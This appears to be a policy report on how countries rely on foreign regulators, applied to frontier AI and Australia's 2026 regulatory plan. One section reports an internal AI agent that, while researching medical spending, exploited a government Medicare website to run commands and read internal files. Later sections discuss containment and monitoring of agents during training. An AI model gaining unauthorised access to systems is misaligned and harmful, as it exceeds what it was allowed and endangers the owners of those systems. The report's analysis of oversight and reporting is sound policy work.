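South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications when it opened in 2018. It cleared them by the end of 2022, partly by using foreign assessments. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023) found that new medicines took a median of 446 days to approve through abridged review, which relied on foreign assessments, and 619 days through full review. When SAHPRA relied on another authority's factory inspection, it needed two or three hours to check it, compared with about six months to complete its own.

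Part of the 173-day difference may come from the applicants, because multinational companies were more likely to supply complete foreign reports and may also have prepared better applications. The study measured speed, so it can't show whether abridged review let more unsafe medicines through. It is still plausible that abridged review speeds up approval. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*, a later trial with a cancer medicine, found that approvals for a new use came three months sooner than expected on average.

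SAHPRA's main difficulty was getting the reports. Only 20 to 30 percent of applications came with the unredacted assessments that abridged review required. If each of those applications saved 173 days, the average saving across all applications would be 35 to 52 days. Companies gave SAHPRA more than 130 letters allowing it to ask foreign regulators for reports directly, but the regulators sent fewer than five reports.

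The easiest reports to obtain have the most influence. *Reliance into Action*, drawing on data from European industry associations, finds that regulators often choose the European Medicines Agency as their reference because it publishes detailed reasons for its decisions. Unredacted American reports are hard to get, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, and few Japanese reports have been translated.

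South African reviewers also kept making their own judgements. For 37 of 50 new medicines, SAHPRA's label listed different contraindications from the reference regulator's, usually more of them, and 42 of the 50 labels differed on pregnancy and breastfeeding. Danks and colleagues see this mainly as reluctance to rely on others. The differences could also reflect reasonable caution about a different population, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

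APACMed (2026), an industry association for medical technology in Asia, reports a concern that reviewers who rely on foreign work may lose their own skills. At SAHPRA, however, new assessors learned from reading the foreign reports, possibly because they also had to write their own conclusions.

### Barakah: a Korean reactor in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear power stations when it ordered four South Korean APR1400 reactors in 2009 for about $20 billion. It set up the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) the same year and recruited experienced regulators from abroad, including its first head, William Travers, a former senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

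Two reactors of the same design in South Korea, Shin Kori 3 and 4, served as the reference plant. The application to build at Barakah drew heavily on their safety analysis, and FANR took account of the Korean regulator's review of the parts the two plants shared. But seawater in the Gulf is much warmer than off the Korean coast, which affects cooling. Barakah also has sandstorms and a 50-hertz power grid, while Korea's grid runs at 60. The Fukushima accident happened during FANR's review and raised questions the original Korean analysis had not addressed.

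FANR then had to decide whether a new company could run the plant. World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence* reports that FANR reviewed a 14,000-page application for the first reactor, made more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information. These totals don't separate checks on Korean findings from new analysis, but they suggest that FANR still had a lot of work to do despite relying on those findings. It also made more than 120 inspections for the third reactor, even though the design and site were the same. World Nuclear News' *Third Barakah unit receives operating licence* lists emergency plans, radioactive waste and staffing among the subjects FANR assessed.

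A design review gives little evidence of whether a builder has followed the design. In 2013 a Korean scandal over forged safety certificates extended to the reference plant, where the operator had to replace cables that failed new tests. A foreign regulator that had accepted Korean paperwork without inspecting anything could have missed the same fault in a plant in its own country.

FANR's head, Christer Viktorsson, said in 2025 that Korean partners' experience had been valuable to the project, according to The Korea Times' *UAE eyes closer ties with Korea beyond Barakah nuclear plant* (2025). The UAE had two advantages that few users of AI have: it could refuse to let a reactor start, and it was a large enough customer to get answers to 2,000 questions.

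### How reliance failed with the 737 MAX

Before 2019, aviation regulators normally followed the lead of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), according to Australian Aviation's *EASA states “pre-conditions” for Boeing 737 MAX’s return*. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated that decision the same month under an EU-US agreement.

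The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down if a sensor indicated an approaching stall. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could set it off. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as less dangerous than it was, which allowed a less rigorous analysis.

The FAA did not catch the mistake. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes the findings of a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, which concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The panel's own report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), adds that the FAA treated the aircraft as a modified version of one first certified in 1967. The FAA's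 review concentrated on the parts that had changed and did not adequately consider how they worked together. MCAS had become much more aggressive during development.

EASA then concentrated on the new features that Boeing and the FAA had pointed out, such as the engines and cockpit displays. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as new or critical. European engineers could therefore follow the agreed procedure and still miss the aircraft's most dangerous system.

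Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, came closer. It evaluated the training that pilots would need. After the crashes, ANAC explained that in January 2018 it had required training on MCAS before airlines could fly the aircraft in Brazil. This local check did not reveal the design flaw, but it meant Brazil's pilots would know about the system when many pilots elsewhere did not.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on 7 November, and EASA adopted the order the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The airline grounded its other 737 MAXs that day.

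China's aviation authority was the first regulator to ground the aircraft, on 11 March. The FAA issued a notice that day supporting the aircraft's continued airworthiness. EASA suspended flights on 12 March, including those by foreign airlines into the EU, and Canada and Brazil acted on 13 March. The FAA followed later that day, after 51 other regulators had acted. The other regulators had no time to repeat the certification, but they needed only the similarity of two crashes and the legal power to ground the aircraft.

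EASA insisted on an independent assessment before the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service. It says that around 20 of its experts worked on the assessment for about 20 months. They found a wiring hazard that the original certification should have eliminated. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's head, Patrick Ky, as saying that the agency had stopped reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects and would review American designs more closely. AJOT's *Europe pledges full scrutiny of U.S. jets as Max signoff nears* reports that the change also applied to Canadian and Brazilian aircraft.

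Smaller regulators could hardly spare 20 experts for 20 months. ANAC says Brazil discussed the conditions for return to service with the American, European and Canadian authorities, then adopted the FAA's directive. So Brazil still relied on the FAA after the crashes, but it had taken part in the discussions behind the directive.

### There is no AI approval to recognise

The medicines, reactor and aircraft cases suggest that a country can safely rely on another regulator's findings under five conditions. The foreign regulator must be competent and independent, its full reports must be available, and the product must be the same in both countries. The relying country must also check whatever differs locally and be able to stop the product's use.

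The EU, Britain and the United States do not approve frontier AI models before release the way the FAA certifies aircraft, so other countries have no approval to recognise. A country can still learn from their findings, but to act on them it needs a decision of its own to apply them to, such as whether public hospitals may buy a model.

Medicines regulators are also careful about using the fastest form of reliance for the newest products. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments* notes that Britain's "Recognition A" route excludes medicines with a first-in-class active substance. WHO suggests regulators may want to start with lower-risk products. Frontier models are new and potentially high-risk, so recognition is a poor first form of reliance for them.

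The main AI testing agreements of 2025 and 2026 fall well short of having one country rely on another regulator's findings. South Korea's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic let its institute work with the developers but don't give it another regulator's findings. Through the Korean institute's tests with Singapore and the international network's joint exercises, institutes share work and learn from one another, but no government commits to using another's verdict.

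*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* has a set of indicators for recognition and cross-border enforcement. One is whether a country's accreditation body has joined IAF and ILAC, international arrangements whose members accept one another's accreditation of laboratories and certifiers. Membership could make a certificate for a company's management procedures easier to use abroad, but it doesn't mean that countries agree on how to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons.

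Relying on another regulator's findings would be easier if countries evaluated models the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if institutes agreed on the steps for evaluating a particular danger and put them into their domestic rules, they would have created a standard. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) expects shared methods to let countries build on each other's results, but warns that a model can score too well if its training data included the test questions. A country relying on that score would then make the same error.

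### Who can share the full report?

The EU AI Office can compel a developer to provide documents, so it may learn things that a tester relying on voluntary access would not. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets, but it allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. A country that wants to rely on the Office should therefore negotiate such an arrangement early, though the Office still wouldn't have to share anything.

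Britain's institute publishes some evaluations, including its work on Claude Mythos Preview. But the British government planned from the start to keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only selected results. This is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass a known test, and a detailed account of a dangerous capability might help an attacker. But an official in Nairobi who reads the published version may not learn which tests the institute skipped or how long it had to test the model. The institute could also lose developers' goodwill if it passed on their secrets.

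Some work at CAISI, the American testing centre, involves national security, so a foreign ministry can't assume it will see the results.

South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, got far more reports from applicants than from other regulators, which suggests asking the company instead. A government buying an AI model could require the developer to supply any official evaluation it has received, along with its response. The developer might need the testing institute's permission to share an evaluation, and it could leave out a bad result. The buyer should therefore ask for a signed list of every government evaluation of the model, including those the developer can't share. An institute could then confirm that the list was complete without revealing its findings.

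### Is it still the same model?

A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its filters or give it new tools without changing its name. Some developers let business customers stay on a fixed version, but the public chatbot may change without notice. The testers may also have examined an early version, or one without the usual refusals.

WHO's idea of sameness is useful here because it covers what a product is made of, how it is made and what it is for. For AI, a record of sameness would need to list at least the model version, its instructions and filters, the tools it can access, and how much computation it may use per answer. A hospital that connects the model to patient records has made a different system, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

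Some findings last longer than others. If testers show that a model can find serious software flaws, a new filter doesn't remove that ability. A measurement showing that a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests can be out of date after one update. If testers don't find a dangerous ability, that is even weaker evidence, because someone may later reveal it with better prompts or tools.

Medicines regulators have a similar problem when a company changes a product after its first approval. SAHPRA's assessors found that undeclared or poorly documented changes slowed abridged reviews, though one argued that such changes did not make the foreign assessment worthless. An AI agency could take the same view and ask for notice of important changes, rerun a short set of secret tests after each one, and seek a new foreign assessment only when the results changed.

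The local check is easier, and AI safety institutes such as Korea's and Singapore's already do this kind of testing. The training requirement set by ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, is a good precedent because it was based on what Brazilian pilots would need to know.

### Trusting a government with an industry to protect

The United States has capable testers, but it is also home to companies they test. In 2025 its testing body, CAISI, published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with American ones. The findings may well be right, and other institutes can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. They usually can't repeat the tests behind a favourable finding about a closed American model.

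The EU AI Office has less of this conflict because the EU hosts no frontier developer, but it has little enforcement record to judge. The British institute has a stronger technical record, but it needs access that developers can refuse and that the US government has already interrupted once.

An origin government can also pressure the regulator that relies on its findings. In January 2026 President Trump threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft unless Canada certified several Gulfstream jets, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026). He also threatened to decertify Canadian-made aircraft. Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026) reports that Canada certified the remaining models in February. The timing doesn't prove that Canadian officials lowered their standards, but a small country's AI agency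 would have to expect similar pressure if it rejected an American clearance.

A country can more safely rely on another regulator's warnings than on its clearances. If American testers report a serious danger in an American model, they are acting against their country's commercial interest, so other governments have good reason to act on the warning. If the testers find nothing, those governments should ask what was tested and seek a second opinion. New Zealand's proposed recognition route for medicines would require approval from two major regulators. For AI, a second assessment would add little if it used the first tester's data, or if both testers depended on the same developer's account of its model.

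To act on a warning, a government also needs the power to stop people using the product. Aviation regulators could ground 387 aircraft because they knew which airlines had them. In Brazil, only Gol did. A government can block a chatbot or tell public hospitals to switch it off, but it can't recall an open-weight model from people's computers. It often doesn't know which hospitals use which model either. A health ministry can find this out without foreign help, and it can make sure that each hospital can work for a week without its model.

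## How does Australia's 2026 plan fare against these conditions?

Australia intends to do more than rely on other countries' findings. On 10 November 2026, its government announced plans for legal duties on frontier AI companies, a regulator to enforce them, and independent tests of the companies' models by Australia's own AI safety institute. Many details are missing because there is no bill yet. But the plan followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, so we can at least ask whether the proposed duties would have helped.

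### Two years of changing plans

In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. The guardrails included testing, human oversight and record-keeping. Much of the design resembled the EU's AI Act. Two months later a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses.

The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 then dropped the guardrails and relied mainly on existing law. The plan's section on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, promised "targeted laws where needed" and made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for responding to its harms. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) took much the same position and promised to review and adapt its laws.

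The plan's main new body was the AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding. The industry minister said it would assess models, work with other governments and publish research (Ayres, 2025). The institute had only recently appointed a general manager when Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, reviewed the government's AI policy in July 2026. Fraser welcomed the new energy but thought most of the government's "priorities" were old initiatives that it had put off for months or years.

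That month Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to carry them out. *AI in Australia's interests*, the press release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, said large data centres would have to pay for new power supply and promised artists control over the use of their work in training. It contained no duties for developers of frontier models. In September the department published a consultation paper on AI training and large data centres, *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026). Until then the standards had been mostly about buildings, electricity and copyright.

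### An agent in the Medicare portal

The agent, an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

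The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI said in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

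OpenAI apologised to Australia on 28 September. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company named the agencies and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk.

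| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

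For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found the breach in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, then took at least 29 days to tell Australia. It emailed an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for a day and a half. The people who would have to decide how to respond didn't hear about it for more than another week.

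### What the review found

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review. Under its *Terms of Reference*, PM&C worked with the national cybersecurity agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, so some of the bodies involved in the slow response helped to assess it.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* was still critical of both sides. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks, were not designed for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early.

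The review made 18 recommendations. One is that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with time limits, covering "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to arrange staff exchanges with frontier developers. A third is to encourage those developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, because this would give the government more leverage over them.

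The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but those on reporting set no start date and call only for officials to consider new rules, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### The plan of 10 November

The government released the recommendations with its plan for frontier developers. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes six safety and security duties for developers of "the most technologically advanced models". The duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026).

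Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of a cybersecurity incident. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and whose models then engage in harmful conduct.

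Reports differ on when the plan might become law. According to the July press release, parliament was expected to pass the standards early in 2027, and the November duties are supposed to form part of them. But EconoTimes reported on 10 November that the government had set no date for introducing the frontier legislation. On 1 December Information Age still expected it in 2027, and no draft was public by early December. The July timetable may therefore hold for data centres but slip for frontier models, particularly if the government puts them in separate bills.

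The table applies the five questions from the research on policy transfer to the three penalised failures and the possible offence. The answers are this report's own, and "unknown" means the answer can't be known without a bill.

| | Safety and security protections | Independent checks | Notifying the government | Failing to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest foreign original | EU Code of Practice; SB 53's safety framework | British testing, with the EU's power to demand access | Incident rules in SB 53 and EU Article 55 | British bribery law |
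| Can Australia reach the company? | Yes for documents; doubtful for training abroad | Only if the US government doesn't object | Probably | Yes for a local subsidiary; doubtful for a parent company abroad |
| Can it get the information? | Mostly from the company itself | Unknown: which version, how early and for how long | Only what the company notices | Mostly from records held abroad |
| Can it judge the information? | Yes, with a few specialists | Not yet | Yes for a known software flaw; harder for a model's behaviour | A court could, with expert witnesses |
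| Does anything follow a breach? | A penalty, size unknown | A penalty, size unknown | A penalty, size unknown | Unknown |
| Does the trigger fit? | Unknown: no threshold for "most advanced" | Unknown: may miss internal models | Unknown: no deadline or list of incidents | Unknown: "harm" has no definition yet |

### Reporting: change the trigger, then copy

A duty to report incidents is the easiest of these to make work, because OpenAI already accepts it in principle. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Supporting the duty doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular deadline or fine, and other developers may be less willing. Still, a report takes a company little work to write,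 even if the resulting embarrassment does it more harm.

But Australia should not copy the Californian rule word for word. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way SB 53 describes, so an exact copy would probably not have covered the incident that led Australia to want a law.

The review's phrase "misaligned behaviour" has the opposite problem. If one training run in a million involved some disobedience, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports, most of them trivial. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer is a better trigger for reporting because a company can recognise it without deciding what the model was "trying" to do. It would also have covered all the known facts of the Medicare case.

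The trigger also has to include models that nobody in Australia can buy, because this agent was an internal one. If the bill applies only to models on the Australian market, it will leave much the same gap as the EU's research exemption. The government's announcement covered companies that operate in Australia, which is broad enough if the bill keeps that scope.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of discovery, as under SB 53, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did. A 72-hour limit would have moved the report up 26 days to 15 August, still 57 days after the breach. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a reporting rule can't shorten that period unless another rule requires the company to monitor its agents. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had since added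 monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in ways it shouldn't.

Australia can improve how it receives incident reports without anyone else's cooperation. It already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, but that duty falls on the victim, which in this case did not know about the incident. A new law could name one office to take reports from developers at any hour and require it to pass them on to the affected agency, the institute and the cybersecurity coordinator the same day. That alone could have saved about a week in September.

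### Protections that developers have already written down

The duty to have safety and security protections is vague. If it requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, Australia can easily copy California or the EU, but it would gain little at first because the leading developers already publish one.

The Medicare breach calls for a stronger response. An internal OpenAI agent reached the open internet without the usual safeguards and attacked a site it should not have attacked. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI has to change how it contains and monitors its models during training, which mostly happens outside Australia. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on training, internal use and "enforceable containment" as a separate gap from access to models and incident reporting. Australia's bill will have the same gap if its protections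 start only when a company releases a product.

A containment rule would be a new demand from a market of only about 28 million people. OpenAI may well comply voluntarily after a public apology, but a company without that history might contest the rule. If the EU orders containment after its own inquiries into the summer's incidents, Australia would do better to copy the EU's rule than to write a different one.

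### Who would do the checking?

The plan's approach to independent checks combines parts of two foreign regimes. The tests resemble Britain's, except that a company that refused them could face a penalty. The plan keeps the testers separate from the regulator that imposes fines, but the institute sits in the industry department, which also wants AI investment. A bill could protect the institute's findings by letting it publish them without the minister's approval.

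The most serious objection is the shortage of qualified testers. Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society has an interest in the answer, but it is a good question. Britain's institute receives several times the whole A$29.9 million every year, and it still took years to assemble its staff.

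The review comes closest to an answer in its proposal for secondments, staff exchanges and technical placements. These would quickly teach the institute how developers test models. But someone on loan from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in assessing an OpenAI model, so the institute would need to keep such people away from their own employer's products. For the first few years, it could repeat a small part of the British tests and focus on Australian systems and data. That would require an agreement to see the full British results, and neither government has announced one.

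Access is a separate problem. Libatique reported on 4 June, in *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*, that Australian agencies and companies had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of controlled access to Mythos, a model it had not released publicly. Eight days later, the US issued its export order against foreign users of Mythos. Penalising a company for refusing a test will not help if the company is obeying its own government. Before passing the duty into law, Australia would need Washington's assurance that developers may comply with it, and even Britain has had trouble keeping such an assurance.

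The parliamentary inquiry, a committee of both main parties, went further. In its early advice in October, it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, much as American nuclear regulators base inspectors at power stations. The US can require this of plants on its own soil, but Australia would have to ask companies based overseas to agree. An inspector might also have missed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's own security team found only by going back through its records. An inspector would have been more useful in August, when OpenAI knew about the breach but the Australian government did not.

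### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Australian law makes it a crime to access restricted data without permission, but the offence generally applies only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. An employee who sets an AI agent to research medical spending may not intend or know about any unauthorised access. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses this problem. Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

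The proposed offence avoids the question of intent by punishing the company for poor precautions. Britain did this for bribery in 2010, and Australia borrowed the idea for foreign bribery in 2024. Under the Australian version, a company is liable when an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Australian prosecutors and company lawyers therefore already know the model, and nothing else in the plan is familiar to them.

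Australia should require the developer to prove that it took reasonable steps, as its bribery law does for companies. If prosecutors must prove that the developer failed to take them, they will need its test results, internal messages and monitoring logs, most of which are in California. If the burden is on the developer, it must bring that evidence itself. But nobody has settled what reasonable steps are for a frontier model, and it would be unfair to convict a company for guessing wrongly. The offence makes more sense once the regulator has published safety standards that a court can use.

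### Would the companies stay, and would Washington allow it?

A developer facing six new duties might put its data centres elsewhere. The government says clear rules will instead build trust and attract investment. There is no evidence yet for either claim. The July standards offer faster approvals, but they also call for companies to pay for power and connections, and the safety duties would add to those costs. A developer can sell to Australians from servers in another country, so Australia might lose a data centre because of the duties and still have access to the product.

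The other worry is whether Australia can enforce its rules against American companies. Its online safety regulator fined X A$610,500 in 2023 for not properly answering questions about child abuse material, and in 2024 the Federal Court held that X had been obliged to answer. That year the same court refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide, when X had already blocked it in Australia. Two cases about one uncooperative company prove little, but they suggest that Australia can enforce a demand for information more easily than a demand to change a service worldwide, which is more encouraging for incident reports than for containment.

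The government hopes to get more leverage by bringing developers into the country. The inquiry wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, including one for a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* says the report supports frontier training in Australia, with conditions on the companies and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

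If a company accepted those terms, Australia would have leverage that other non-frontier nations lack. Its inspectors could visit the site, its courts could order the training to stop, and the company would have equipment there to lose. But a government that has spent years attracting a data centre will be reluctant to close it, and the company will know that. Australia would be in a stronger position if it wrote the access condition into law before the first developer signed a contract, when it would have less to lose by insisting.

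## How else can these countries reduce global AI risk?

A country can set conditions on frontier training at home, as Australia hopes to, and so affect dangerous models without copying another country's law. It can also bring rival developers and states together, help verify an agreement between the United States and China, control exports of chipmaking machines, strengthen its own defences or pay for research. Some non-frontier nations have more power over the inputs to frontier models than over the models themselves. Analysts disagree about whether these countries should use that power to restrain AI development or to secure a better place in it.

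### Summits and what remained of them

In May 2024 South Korea and Britain held a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set themselves. Four more companies signed later, and about a dozen of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025.

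Not all of these resulted from the Seoul summit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs beforehand. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit's opening, so the deadline probably had an effect.

Developers faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the developers' policies contain firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. It also notes that Anthropic would allow weaker safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without the required ones. One careless developer can therefore lead a more careful one to loosen its promise.

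In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, including Americans and Chinese, to work on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing AI systems, building trustworthy ones and controlling them in use. Rivals can share some of this work because a better way to detect a failing safeguard helps both sides and reveals little about how to build a stronger model. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for grant proposals, lists the Consensus among the steps middle powers have already taken to make AI safer. That gives it too much credit unless funders use it to choose projects, because it has no budget and imposes no obligations.

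The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was larger and had a broader agenda. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) reports that more than 100 countries took part and 88 signed the New Delhi Declaration. The paper welcomes the summit's attention to AI's role in development as well as its dangers. Companies also made the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which aim to produce more evidence about frontier AI's use and safety in poorer countries. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* supports that aim but says the commitments need stronger implementation.

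The summit also launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which has five flagship projects, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*. The network may prove more useful than the declaration, since outsiders can check in two years whether its projects have published anything.

Participation in these events is uneven. CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit* reports that only two African heads of state went to New Delhi, from Mauritius and Seychelles. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a survey that found only six of 40 countries had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. Rich countries sometimes decline to sign too, as the United States and Britain did with the Paris declaration in 2025.

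Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham made human control of AI central to the presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says a proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Six days later Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing in Britain. The two positions are consistent if the compact is voluntary, but Britain will find it harder to ask others for checks it won't require itself. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the presidency could help secure global guardrails against loss of control, but only if the United States and China join in.

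### Checking a deal between the United States and China

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they said they would reopen a government dialogue on AI safety that had been on hold since 2024, Chatham House reports. Axios reported in September that Washington had also announced a channel for AI incidents. After a November meeting in Shenzhen, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman saw nothing significant in the results. Neither country has publicly accepted a limit on what it may train, so there is no limit to verify yet.

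If they did accept one, each would want proof that the other was complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty led by the two countries that would cap the scale of AI training. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

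An inspector who sees enough of a data centre's work to rule out a forbidden training run may also see the model's weights or training methods. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home.

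Norway and Britain have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. From 2007 they developed an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation from a closed container but shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. The full reading could reveal the weapon's design. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so it could do the research without holding any secrets. In an early exercise it played the nuclear state, and Britain played the inspector. Their work suggests that a country outside an arms race can help design tools to end it. But no nuclear power has yet used the device to verify a real disarmament treaty.

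An AI version might sit in a data centre and report only whether the chips' activity matched a declared job. Swiss or Singaporean engineers could build it while American and Chinese experts watched every step, and keep identical copies for either side to take apart. This would answer part of China's objection, since the inspectors would never see the weights. It would not help with undeclared data centres.

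Astralis Foundation lists neutral verification among the roles open to middle powers, and Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for emergency back-channels. China might not accept Britain as neutral, given its intelligence ties to Washington. Switzerland and Singapore have a better claim to neutrality, although both rely heavily on American technology. The work would cost less than most of the other options here, but it takes years, so a host that waits for a treaty before starting will probably be too late.

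### The machines and chips behind frontier AI

A few places outside the United States and China make goods that frontier developers can't easily do without. Their governments have more legal power over these goods than over any model, because they can refuse export licences to companies on their territory.

| Place | What it supplies | Its legal power | Who else has a say | Likely cost of using it |
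|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns | Export licences | The United States, through rules on American parts; Germany, home of the optics supplier Zeiss | Lost sales and retaliation |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Export licences | The United States, for some equipment | Customers look for other suppliers |
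| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Export licences | The United States, through its own export rules | Damage to the country's largest export industry |
| Taiwan | TSMC's manufacturing of advanced chips | Export licences | American chip designers and export officials | Damage to its main industry and to American support against China |

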